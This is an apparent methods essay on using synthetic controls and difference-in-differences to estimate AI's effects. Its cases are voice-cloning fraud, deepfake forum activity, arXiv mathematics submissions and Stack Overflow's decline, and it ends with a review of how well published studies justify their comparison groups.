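### Shocks that leave no trace in the past

Even if a synthetic control matches its target perfectly for twenty years, that can't show whether the donors will share the target's next shock. Degli Esposti, Spreckelsen and colleagues demonstrate this in *Can synthetic controls improve causal inference in interrupted time series evaluations*, using Florida's 2005 "stand your ground" law, which extended the right to use lethal force in self-defence to public places. Homicides rose by 18.6% relative to four states selected by earlier researchers, and by 12.9% relative to a synthetic control drawn from 15 states.

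Degli Esposti and colleagues then added an artificial jump in homicides in Maryland and Connecticut at the time of Florida's law, to represent some other event that had also affected Florida. Comparing Florida with those two states made the apparent effect of the law disappear, which would be the right answer in that scenario. The synthetic control still gave 12.9%, because its weights came from earlier years, when nothing in the data showed that Maryland and Connecticut were the states to use.

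Like Lopez Bernal and colleagues, they would start by listing likely shocks. They would then limit the donor pool to places that shared those shocks. If there are too few such places, they prefer a single well-chosen area or a negative control outcome.

The fraud example has the same weakness. If, as in the earlier comparison of five crimes, the true effect is 200 reports and voice cloning caused 5 points of the rise in text-message phishing, the synthetic estimate of 240 contains two errors. Contamination of text-message phishing lowers the estimate by 0.6 × 5 points, or 30 reports. Doorstep fraud and burglary raise it by 70 reports, because they share fewer of the target's shocks. Neither error would show up in the fit, which was perfect in every earlier year.

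### Hospital diagnoses as donors

Donors can also be other outcomes in the same place. Bruhn, Hetterich and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the population-level impact of vaccines using synthetic controls*, used other diagnoses as donors to study vaccines against pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia. Brazil, Chile, Ecuador, Mexico and the United States had introduced the vaccines for infants nationwide, so there was no unvaccinated region to compare. But each country had records of hospital stays for many other illnesses, and changes in access to care or in the population's health would affect those stays as well as stays for pneumonia.

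They excluded diagnoses that the vaccine might influence and used a Bayesian regression, rather than Abadie's formula, to weight the rest by how well they jointly explained past pneumonia. Among Brazilians aged 80 and over, the estimated change in pneumonia after the vaccine was +25% in a simpler model that adjusted only for the total number of non-respiratory hospital stays. With the synthetic control, it was −2% (interval −14% to +11%). Many other illnesses had also become more common in hospital records for this age group, so the vaccine probably did not cause the 25% rise. Among infants, pneumonia fell by an average of 20% across the five countries.

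The hardest decision was whether to include bronchitis and bronchiolitis as donors. These illnesses share causes with pneumonia, including a common winter virus, so they help to predict its epidemics. But the vaccine may also prevent some cases of them, in which case including them should make the vaccine look less effective. In Chile, however, including them made it look more effective. Dropping a doubtful donor removes any contamination but also makes the prediction lose whatever the donor contributed, and that loss can change the estimate more than removing the contamination does.

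Bruhn and colleagues also checked whether the estimated declines were larger for more specific diagnoses, as they should be if the effect is real, because the vaccine could prevent a larger share of those cases. Among American infants, invasive pneumococcal disease fell by 59%, pneumonia attributed to pneumococcus or affecting a whole lobe of the lung by 39%, and pneumonia of all kinds by 14%. The synthetic control gave this ordering in most age groups, while the simpler models gave it only among children.

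The method did less well with the 2009 influenza pandemic. The pandemic changed the relationship between pneumonia and the other diagnoses, and seems to have biased some estimates for older children and younger adults.

### From diagnoses to crimes

Police records, like hospital records, cover many outcomes in one population. A researcher studying voice cloning could start with every type of recorded crime, remove those that voice cloning might make easier or that gangs might give up in order to use it, and use past data to weight the rest. If a new computer system then raised all recorded crime, the synthetic series would rise too.

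The check on specific diagnoses would also work well for voice cloning. Cloned voices should cause the largest percentage increase in fraud by callers posing as relatives, a smaller one in all impostor fraud, and the smallest in all fraud. If the estimates were in the opposite order, something other than voice cloning would probably be responsible.

Crimes are harder to use as comparison outcomes than diagnoses in one way, because offenders can switch from one type of crime to another, whereas a pneumonia vaccine doesn't affect how many people break a leg.

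Researchers should also report how much the estimate depends on the donors with the largest weights. *The impact and cost-effectiveness of introducing the 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine*, a study in Iceland, repeatedly removed the most important diagnosis and refitted the model to the rest, and the results barely changed. A fraud estimate that depended entirely on text-message phishing as a donor would fail this test.

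### Deepfake forums after a law and a closure

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, uses other genres of pornography as donors. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including synthetic ones. The deepfake pornography site Mr. Deepfakes closed a week later. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the two events as one and compared sections for synthetic sexual images with other sections of the same sites. They named only one of the three sites, the message board 4chan, to avoid sending visitors to the others.

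| Site and section | Outcome | Weekly gap | Rank by ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
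| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

A contributor counted as new if they had not posted in the previous two months. The 4chan section is for requests of all kinds, but 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts were requests for synthetic sexual images of someone.

The 4chan result has the largest gap but the weakest evidence. With only ten usable series, its p-value could not have been below 0.10. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark it as significant because it reached that minimum, but one of the ten series would have ranked first even if nothing had happened. 4chan had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, and activity did not recover until about 19 May. If people who wanted fake images came back sooner than users of the other boards, the gap would have opened even without a law or closure.

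On Website A, posts began to exceed the synthetic series in mid-March, weeks before the vote. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start date back to 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap rose slightly, to 763 posts a week. Users may have been anticipating the American law, reacting to the British one, or posting more for some unrelated reason. The rise looks real, but its timing makes it less likely that the vote and the closure were its only causes.

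Users who move between genres could bias the result in either direction. If regular users of Website A switched from posting other pornography to posting fakes, the donor counts would fall and the gap would be too large. If people arriving from Mr. Deepfakes also posted in the other sections, the donor counts would rise and the gap would be too small. On Website B, one post can carry several tags, so an AI-generated cartoon can count towards both the target and a donor.

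Website A's totals give a rough estimate of how large this bias could be. Its other sections had about 20,000 posts a week. If all 737 extra posts had replaced posts there, spread evenly, those sections would have shrunk by about 4%. The synthetic series averaged roughly 1,200 posts a week, so it would have been about 45 too low, which is small compared with 737. The bias could be much larger if users had mainly left the few sections with the most weight. A list of the weights and the posting histories of individual users would help to show whether they did.

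Relabelling is a more serious possibility on Website B. Weekly posts tagged "celebrities" fell by 65 relative to their synthetic series, while those tagged "AI-generated" rose by 103. Some uploaders may have switched from the first tag to the second, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge.

They conclude that the two events moved activity between sites rather than suppressing it. Mr. Deepfakes hosted 48,734 posts over seven years, an average of about 130 a week. Its users alone probably don't explain 737 extra posts a week on Website A, unless Mr. Deepfakes had become much busier towards the end or counted posts differently.

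The counterfactual is a world with AI image generators but without the law and the closure, so none of these figures estimates the harm from the generators, which people could use both before and after April 2025. Estimating that harm would require an earlier start date. Other genres would then be poor donors, because people can use the same software to make pictures for almost any of them.

### Mathematics papers in 2026

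*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) applies the method to arXiv, where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. More papers mean more work for the people who check them, though the increase is not a harm in itself. In late 2025 and January 2026, arXiv tightened its rules on who may submit after its staff could not keep up with a rise in unscientific papers.

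The mathematics section listed 47,127 papers from January to August 2026, up 33.5% from 35,307 in the same months of 2025. Nee and colleagues built the synthetic series from 18 other sections, including astrophysics, condensed matter and computer science. They fitted the weights to monthly data from January 2018 to December 2025, with a small penalty that stopped a few sections from dominating. The synthetic series reached 42,113 papers, and the actual count was 11.9% higher.

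Among the 15 sections that the method could fit well enough, mathematics had the largest ratio of later to earlier error. That gives a p-value of 1/15, or 0.067, again the lowest possible. The rank is weaker evidence than it seems, because the surge in mathematics was the reason for the study, and whichever section had surged most would probably have ranked near the top.

Earlier years give a better idea of how large the method's errors can be. Nee and colleagues refitted the weights without the latest data and predicted January to August of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Mathematics was 1.1% above the prediction in 2023, 1.9% above in 2024 and 6.6% below in 2025. The 11.9% gap is larger than any of these, though less than twice the largest. The new submission rules could also account for part of the gap if they held back papers in the donor fields more than in mathematics.

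The 11.9% leaves out part of AI's effect on mathematics, because researchers in the donor fields use AI as well. Nee and colleagues cite a study of 2.1 million preprints in which output rose by 24% to 89% among authors in several fields who appeared to have adopted AI. The donor fields also grew quickly in 2026, with quantum physics up 30%, theoretical high-energy physics up 20% and condensed matter up 16%.

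As a result, the counterfactual for mathematics is itself 19% above the actual count for 2025. The data can't show what the increase would have been without AI. If it had been 5%, to take a hypothetical figure, there would have been about 37,100 mathematics papers without AI. AI would then have added about 10,000, twice the 5,000 in the gap.

The choice of dates also removes some of AI's effect. The fitting period includes three years in which mathematicians already had ChatGPT, so the weights are fitted to reproduce whatever AI had added by the end of 2025. The gap is the rise in mathematics in 2026 beyond the change in a weighted mix of other fields, which AI and everything else also affected. Nee and colleagues say they have identified an anomaly rather than the share of it that AI caused.

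### The best match is often the most exposed

The results from different donor pools show how hard this problem is to avoid. All rows below use data from 2018 onwards, and the fitting error is in log points.

| Donor pool | Error before 2026 | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main pool plus mathematical physics | 0.032 | 11.2% |
| Main pool | 0.034 | 11.9% |
| Main pool without computer science, quantum physics and statistics | 0.033 | 14.7% |
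| Six fields outside physics | 0.126 | −3.4% |

Mathematical physics is the field closest to mathematics, and adding it improves the fit. But it also grew by 31% in 2026, and many of its papers appear in both sections, so including it makes the estimated rise in mathematics too small. Removing three fields where AI use is probably heavy increases the gap to 14.7% and leaves the fit almost unchanged, so 14.7% is the more believable estimate of the extra rise in mathematics. The six fields outside physics fit nearly four times as badly as the main pool, so their gap of −3.4% is weak evidence.

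Series tend to move together because the same things influence them, and a new technology is likely to affect them together too. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) shows in a simulation that the weights can favour the donors most closely related to the target. This increases the bias if those donors are also the most contaminated. Judging a synthetic control by its fit alone therefore encourages researchers to include exposed donors.

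Dropping every suspect donor can leave too few to match the target. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) proposes a test for choosing which to drop. It predicts each donor's later values from earlier data, excludes donors that depart from the prediction, and calculates how large the bias could be if the test wrongly keeps or excludes a donor. In a study of AI harms, a recession would also make donors depart from their predictions, so the test could exclude the donors the researcher needs to account for the recession.

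Another approach keeps the affected donors and corrects for them. Di Stefano and Mellace (2024), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, build a synthetic series for the affected donor as well as for the target, which gives one equation for each. Suppose voice cloning raised impostor fraud by 20 points and text-message phishing by 5. Phishing has a weight of 0.6 in synthetic impostor fraud, and impostor fraud has a weight of 0.5 in synthetic phishing. The researcher would observe these gaps:

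gap for impostor fraud = 20 − 0.6 × 5 = 17

gap for phishing = 5 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.

We can recover both effects by replacing the 20 and the 5 with unknowns and solving the two equations. This works only if both synthetic series would have matched their targets without voice cloning, and if some of the other donors are unaffected. In the mathematics study, AI has probably affected every donor.

### Augmented and difference-in-differences versions

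Sometimes no weighted average fits well. If impostor fraud had grown faster than every donor for years, the synthetic series would always lag behind it. An augmented synthetic control uses a statistical model to correct the mismatch:

counterfactual = Σ wⱼYⱼₜ + (m₁ₜ − Σ wⱼmⱼₜ).

Here mⱼₜ is the model's prediction for series j at time t, based on its past. If the synthetic series used to be 4 points below the target, and the model predicts that 3 points of that gap will remain, the researcher adds 3 to the counterfactual. The correction is only as accurate as the model, and it can move the counterfactual outside the range of the donors, which the original limits on the weights were meant to prevent.

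A different repair suits a target that has the right shape at the wrong level, such as a town that has always had more fraud than any other. The researcher adds a constant, α, and chooses it together with the weights to minimise

Σ (Y₁ₜ − α − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ)².

The synthetic series then has to match only the target's movements. With equal weights for all donors, this is ordinary difference-in-differences. Fitting the weights relaxes the parallel trends assumption, because only the weighted average of the donors has to move in parallel with the target. Synthetic difference-in-differences also weights the earlier periods, so that the years most like the later ones count more.

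Abadie warns that a constant gap can be a problem. For example, poor countries may grow faster than rich ones, so two countries at different income levels may not move in parallel. Similarly, a town with very high fraud might be near the point where offenders run out of easy victims. Neither version deals with contamination.

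## How well published studies justify their comparisons

A bad comparison can produce just as narrow a confidence interval as a good one, so readers have to judge the comparison from what the researchers say about it. Six questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Do the researchers explain why the capability left the comparison unaffected, or nearly so?
2. Do they check this with data on who used AI?
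3. Do they name other events of the time and show that these affected both series?
4. Do they test earlier trends with more than a glance at a graph?
5. Do they repeat the analysis with a different kind of comparison?
6. Did they fix the comparison before seeing the results?

The table applies these questions to ten studies. Seven appeared in earlier sections and cover crime, online platforms, programming and jobs. Two of the other three study Stack Overflow: Burtch, Lee and Chen's *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024) and Han, Kim and colleagues' *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026). The third is Ibrahim and Zaki's *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026). This is not a systematic review. The selection favours well-known studies and those that explain their methods at length, and another reader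 might answer several of the questions differently.

"Partly" means a reason or check covers only some of the problem, and "not reported" means the researchers describe no such check. For earlier trends, a study gets a "yes" only if it goes beyond a non-significant test, for example by testing a false start date, using a much longer record or allowing for different trends.

| Study | Outcome | Reason given | AI use checked | Other events | Earlier trends | Second comparison | Fixed in advance |
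|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luu and Samuel | Cybercrime reports | No comparison | Not reported | Partly | No | No | Not reported |
| Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro | Posts on deepfake forums | Partly | Not reported | Partly | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow posts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not reported |
| Burtch and colleagues | Stack Overflow visits and questions | Partly | Not reported | No | Partly | Partly | Not reported |
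| Han and colleagues | Stack Overflow questions | No comparison | Not reported | Not reported | Partly | No | Not reported |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Reddit posts | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Corpus and colleagues | Petitions | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liu | Chatbot vocabulary | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Programmers' output | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Not reported |
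| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young people's jobs | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The two studies of direct harm, in the top rows, do worse than most of the others, with one "yes" between them compared with five for Corpus and colleagues. This is only weak evidence that research on direct harm is less well controlled in general, because the table has just two such studies. Burtch and colleagues and Han and colleagues have no "yes", despite studying a platform with excellent records. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also estimate the effect of a law and a site closure, not of an AI capability. The table has only one study of jobs, although Meng and Chen's test on two earlier recessions suggests that some researchers in that field look hard for confounders.

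Research on harm could plausibly lag behind because data on misuse are harder to get. Anyone can download Stack Overflow's full history, and Change.org's staff confirmed the launch dates of the writing tool to Corpus and colleagues, but nobody has a list of the fraudsters who use voice-cloning software.

### Where the answers are weakest

Only Brynjolfsson and colleagues both name several competing explanations and test whether these would affect their two groups differently. Most of the other researchers only name one or two events. Burtch and colleagues acknowledge that their results are causal only if nothing else happened at the same time, and give the example of a rival community drawing programmers away. Luu and Samuel adjust only for the price of Bitcoin.

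Data on AI use often don't cover the comparison group. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues analysed a survey of 89,184 software developers and found that ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely than similar non-users to contribute to Stack Overflow every week, which supports the idea that ChatGPT reduced posting there. But the survey recruited people through Stack Overflow and related sites, so it is little help in estimating how many people on the Russian, Chinese and mathematics comparison sites also used ChatGPT.

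Ibrahim and Zaki come closer by looking for AI-written text in both of their groups. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice, such as legal or technical help, with 90 hobby communities, such as knitting. If AI-written posts had replaced some human requests for advice, the number of posts could have stayed level while human posting fell. The share of AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities. Ibrahim and Zaki calculate that a difference of 5.1 points would have been needed to hide even the smallest decline that earlier research had reported on Reddit. A detector can't show how many people stopped posting because they had asked a chatbot instead, so the table has "partly" here.

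The studies are weakest on the last question, whether the researchers chose their comparison before seeing the results. Corpus and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, including the main outcome, whether a petition received a comment within 30 days. They also say where they went beyond the plan. Their finding that petitions became more alike was one such addition, so it deserves a little more caution than the result on comments. Ibrahim and Zaki sorted their communities into groups before calculating any outcomes, and Liu fixed the list of chatbot words before reading the posts. The other researchers may have tried only one comparison, but a reader can't tell.

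### Changing the comparison for Stack Overflow

Several teams have studied how much ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, so readers can see how the estimate changes with the comparison.

| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burtch and colleagues | Daily visits | Weighted mix of popular websites | 12%, by March 2023 |
| Burtch and colleagues | Questions | Same topics a year earlier | About 20% within 15 weeks |
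| Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Questions and answers | Four other question-and-answer sites | 25% by late April 2023 |
| Han and colleagues | Questions about 30 programming languages | Stack Overflow's own earlier trend | 80% after three years |

(The figure of 20% comes from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' summary of the Burtch study.)

To estimate how much ChatGPT reduced visits to Stack Overflow, Burtch and colleagues built a synthetic control from the 1,000 most popular websites using LASSO, a form of regression that discards most of the candidate series. The control closely matched Stack Overflow's traffic before ChatGPT's release, but a close match was easy to get because they had only three months of earlier data and about ten times as many candidate sites as days. They also don't explain why ChatGPT would not have affected traffic to the chosen sites. If it drew visitors away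 from those sites too, the estimated 12% decline is too small.

For questions, the study compared the change from autumn to winter in 2022–23 with the change over the same months a year earlier, using the 50 most popular topics. This historical-cohort control removes ordinary seasonal patterns but not the effects of events that occurred only in the winter of 2022–23.

A comparison with the previous year removes a steady trend. If questions were falling by 1% a month in both winters, the two declines would cancel out. Ibrahim and Zaki's objection, that the comparison leaves long-running trends in the estimate, applies if the decline was speeding up. Suppose that even without ChatGPT, questions would have fallen by 1% a month in the first winter and 3% a month in the second. The midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods are nearly three months apart, so the faster decline would create a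 false effect of about 5%, a quarter of the reported 20%.

Burtch and colleagues ran the same year-on-year comparison separately on Stack Overflow and on Reddit's programming communities, rather than subtracting Reddit's change from Stack Overflow's. They found no decline on Reddit, which they attribute to stronger social ties among its users that a chatbot can't replace. Reddit's total could also have stayed flat because some programmers left for ChatGPT while others arrived from Stack Overflow.

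Ibrahim and Zaki's results make the social explanation less convincing. Posts in their advice communities rose by about 5% relative to the hobby communities, and they could rule out a fall of more than 3.4%. People go to a legal-advice forum mainly for information, so a chatbot should be a good substitute for it. However, the 3.4% limit is less firm than it seems, because it depends on the estimate having come out positive. They calculated that the design could reliably detect only a fall of about 14%.

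### Three years of decline

Han and colleagues studied 2.3 million Stack Overflow questions posted from November 2020 to November 2025. They projected the trend from the two years before ChatGPT's release and found that the number of questions was 80% below that projection by the end of the period. This is consistent with the earlier 25%, because the two figures are more than two years apart, and in that time chatbots improved greatly and many more people started using them.

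Projecting a trend for three years from two years of data is normally risky, but here the fall is so large that a moderate error would barely matter. Suppose the projection was flat, but without ChatGPT, Stack Overflow would have kept losing 11% of its posts a year. After three years, posts would have been at about 70% of their starting level. The actual count, at 20%, would still be 72% below that. For AI to have had no effect, posts would have had to fall by more than 40% a year for some other reason.

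It is harder to say which AI tools caused the fall and how much of it was direct. Han and colleagues' counterfactual is a world without ChatGPT or anything that followed it, including coding assistants. The decline may also have reinforced itself, since people have less reason to post questions on a site where fewer people answer. That would still be an effect of AI, but banning chatbots might not bring the questions back.

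They also had a language model sort a sample of 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty, to see which kinds had disappeared. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Advanced questions rose only as a share of the total. If Python questions also fell to a fifth of their projected number, and the shares would otherwise have stayed the same, basic questions fell about 96% below projection and advanced ones about 28%.

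The sorting is somewhat uncertain. Four people rated 324 questions by hand but all agreed on only 124, and Han and colleagues checked the model against those. The model may have done worse on the unclear cases. But the code in the questions also became more complex, a finding that doesn't depend on anyone's rating. When Han and colleagues repeated the topic analysis on data from 2019–2022, they found no shift like the one after ChatGPT.

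### Who stopped posting

All three studies of Stack Overflow find a decline after ChatGPT's release that was larger for popular programming languages or topics. Chatbots had more public examples of these to learn from, so the pattern supports AI as the cause. A general loss of interest in the site would not obviously have caused a larger decline for Python than for Fortran.

The studies disagree about which users left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after the release, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time users fell by only 8% relative to the comparison sites, while posts by users with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by about 22%.

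The comparison sites are probably not the main reason for the disagreement, because the raw counts on Stack Overflow also show larger falls among people who had posted before. The studies' different definitions of a new user may matter more. Someone who opened an account in 2015 and first posted in 2023 is established if the researcher measures account age, but new if the researcher counts posts. Burtch and colleagues also looked only at questions, while the other team included answers.

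Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, give a third answer. They sorted users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more, while those who had mostly answered questions answered fewer.

Part of this could have happened without ChatGPT. Users counted as mostly asking if they had at least ten posts and 80% or more were questions. Some will have met that threshold because of an unusual year, perhaps while learning a new language, and would have drifted back towards a normal mix. Sorting users by their activity in 2020 and following them through 2021 would show how large this drift usually is.

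A change in method can also change the estimate within a single research project. According to Ibrahim and Zaki, a study by Xue and colleagues estimated the decline on Stack Overflow at 2.6% in its first version and 14% in a later one.

### What false start dates can reveal

Ibrahim and Zaki repeated their whole analysis at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, and the results are a good argument for doing this more often. After ChatGPT's release, posts in six communities for idle curiosity, such as one where people ask for simple explanations, fell by 18% relative to the hobby communities (p = 0.002). But they had already been shrinking by about 18% a year relative to the same hobby communities, so the earlier trend accounts for the whole drop. Without the earlier dates, a researcher could easily have concluded that people were taking these questions to a chatbot.

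They suggest that similar drift could account for any of the five earlier estimates they reviewed, including those for Stack Overflow. That goes too far, because drift between groups of Reddit communities shows that such errors can be large, not that Stack Overflow's decline was one of them. They also say that none of the five studies used a comparison from the same months that AI could not easily replace, but Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose their four sites for roughly that reason.

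*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of software developers at one company, compared AI users with non-users in the same month. Comparing all the developers before and after each model release would have mixed the effect of the release with a company-wide rise in AI use. When the study tried that before-and-after comparison on a false release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, it also found apparent effects. Comparing users with non-users misses any effect a new model had on both groups.

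False treatments are less useful when the data are noisy. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) examined whether publishers lost visitors because they blocked AI systems. As a check, it treated some publishers that never blocked as if they had. None of the false effects was statistically significant, but the estimates varied a lot and some were negative, like the real effect. The lack of significance is reassuring only if the estimates were precise enough to detect a false effect large enough to cause concern.

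### Practice across the social sciences

There are few good figures on how often researchers run these checks. In *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences*, Rovera, Burlacu and colleagues (2026) wrote 76 questions for judging six types of study and had experts apply them to 140 papers. The questions include whether the researchers considered early reactions to a policy, and whether their test of earlier trends could have detected a divergence large enough to matter.

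The paper tested whether software could answer such questions, so it doesn't report how many studies passed each check. It does show how hard the judgement is. Three experts independently assessed 24 papers, and Rovera and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.93 on the type of study but 0.75 on its quality. For the quality of difference-in-differences studies, it was 0.69, based on only two papers.

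None of their questions about difference-in-differences covers whether the treatment also affected the comparison group, though their questions about synthetic controls cover whether the researchers excluded donors affected by a similar policy or shock. A study that used mathematics forums as its comparison in 2026 could therefore do well on every question about difference-in-differences and still have a badly contaminated comparison. This omission is small for most policies, since a law in one state usually has little effect in another, but whether the treatment affected the comparison group may be the most important question for AI.

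Bilinski and Hatfield's review is still the most useful count of how researchers test earlier trends. Just over half of its 51 medical papers relied on judging a graph by eye. Bots and colleagues' figures on negative controls cover only papers that used one, so they can't show how many other papers should have used one. No survey seems to have counted how often researchers defend a donor pool, or how often studies of AI check for AI use in the comparison.

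### When a weaker design is still useful

Researchers who publish without a good comparison can say that waiting also has risks. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. They also note that documented cases of AI-assisted fraud and abuse are common, but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are limited.

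Usage data may never exist for some crimes, and counts of forum threads are a poor substitute. Hughes and colleagues, for example, saw one of the sharpest increases in discussions of AI and employment, around the releases of Claude 4 and GPT-5.

For AI, waiting can also make the evidence worse, because comparisons such as the mathematics forums stop being valid over time. This is a strong reason to collect data on possible comparison outcomes before a capability spreads, and to publish early estimates as provisional.

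It is a weaker argument for leaving out a comparison that already exists. Luu and Samuel, for example, could have used reports of automated password guessing. Their hypothesis predicts only that the release "is associated with" more malicious activity, but they describe their results as support for claims about AI's adverse effects, and recommend new training and policies partly on that basis. An uncontrolled series can support a warning that reports rose faster than expected and that someone should find out why, but not an estimate of how many crimes AI caused.

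How much this matters depends on the decision. A bank that sees police reports of impostor fraud rise from 1,000 a month to 1,500 has good reason to phone customers back before making large transfers. The check is useful whether the extra callers are cloning voices or imitating them unaided, so the bank can act on the police figures alone.

A government considering a ban on voice-cloning software needs to know how much fraud the software adds. Suppose a ban would prevent all of that fraud but harm legitimate users as much as 250 frauds a month harm the public. If doorstep fraud is the comparison, the software is estimated to add 300 frauds a month and the ban is worthwhile, but if text-message phishing is the comparison, the estimate falls to 150 and the ban does more harm than good.
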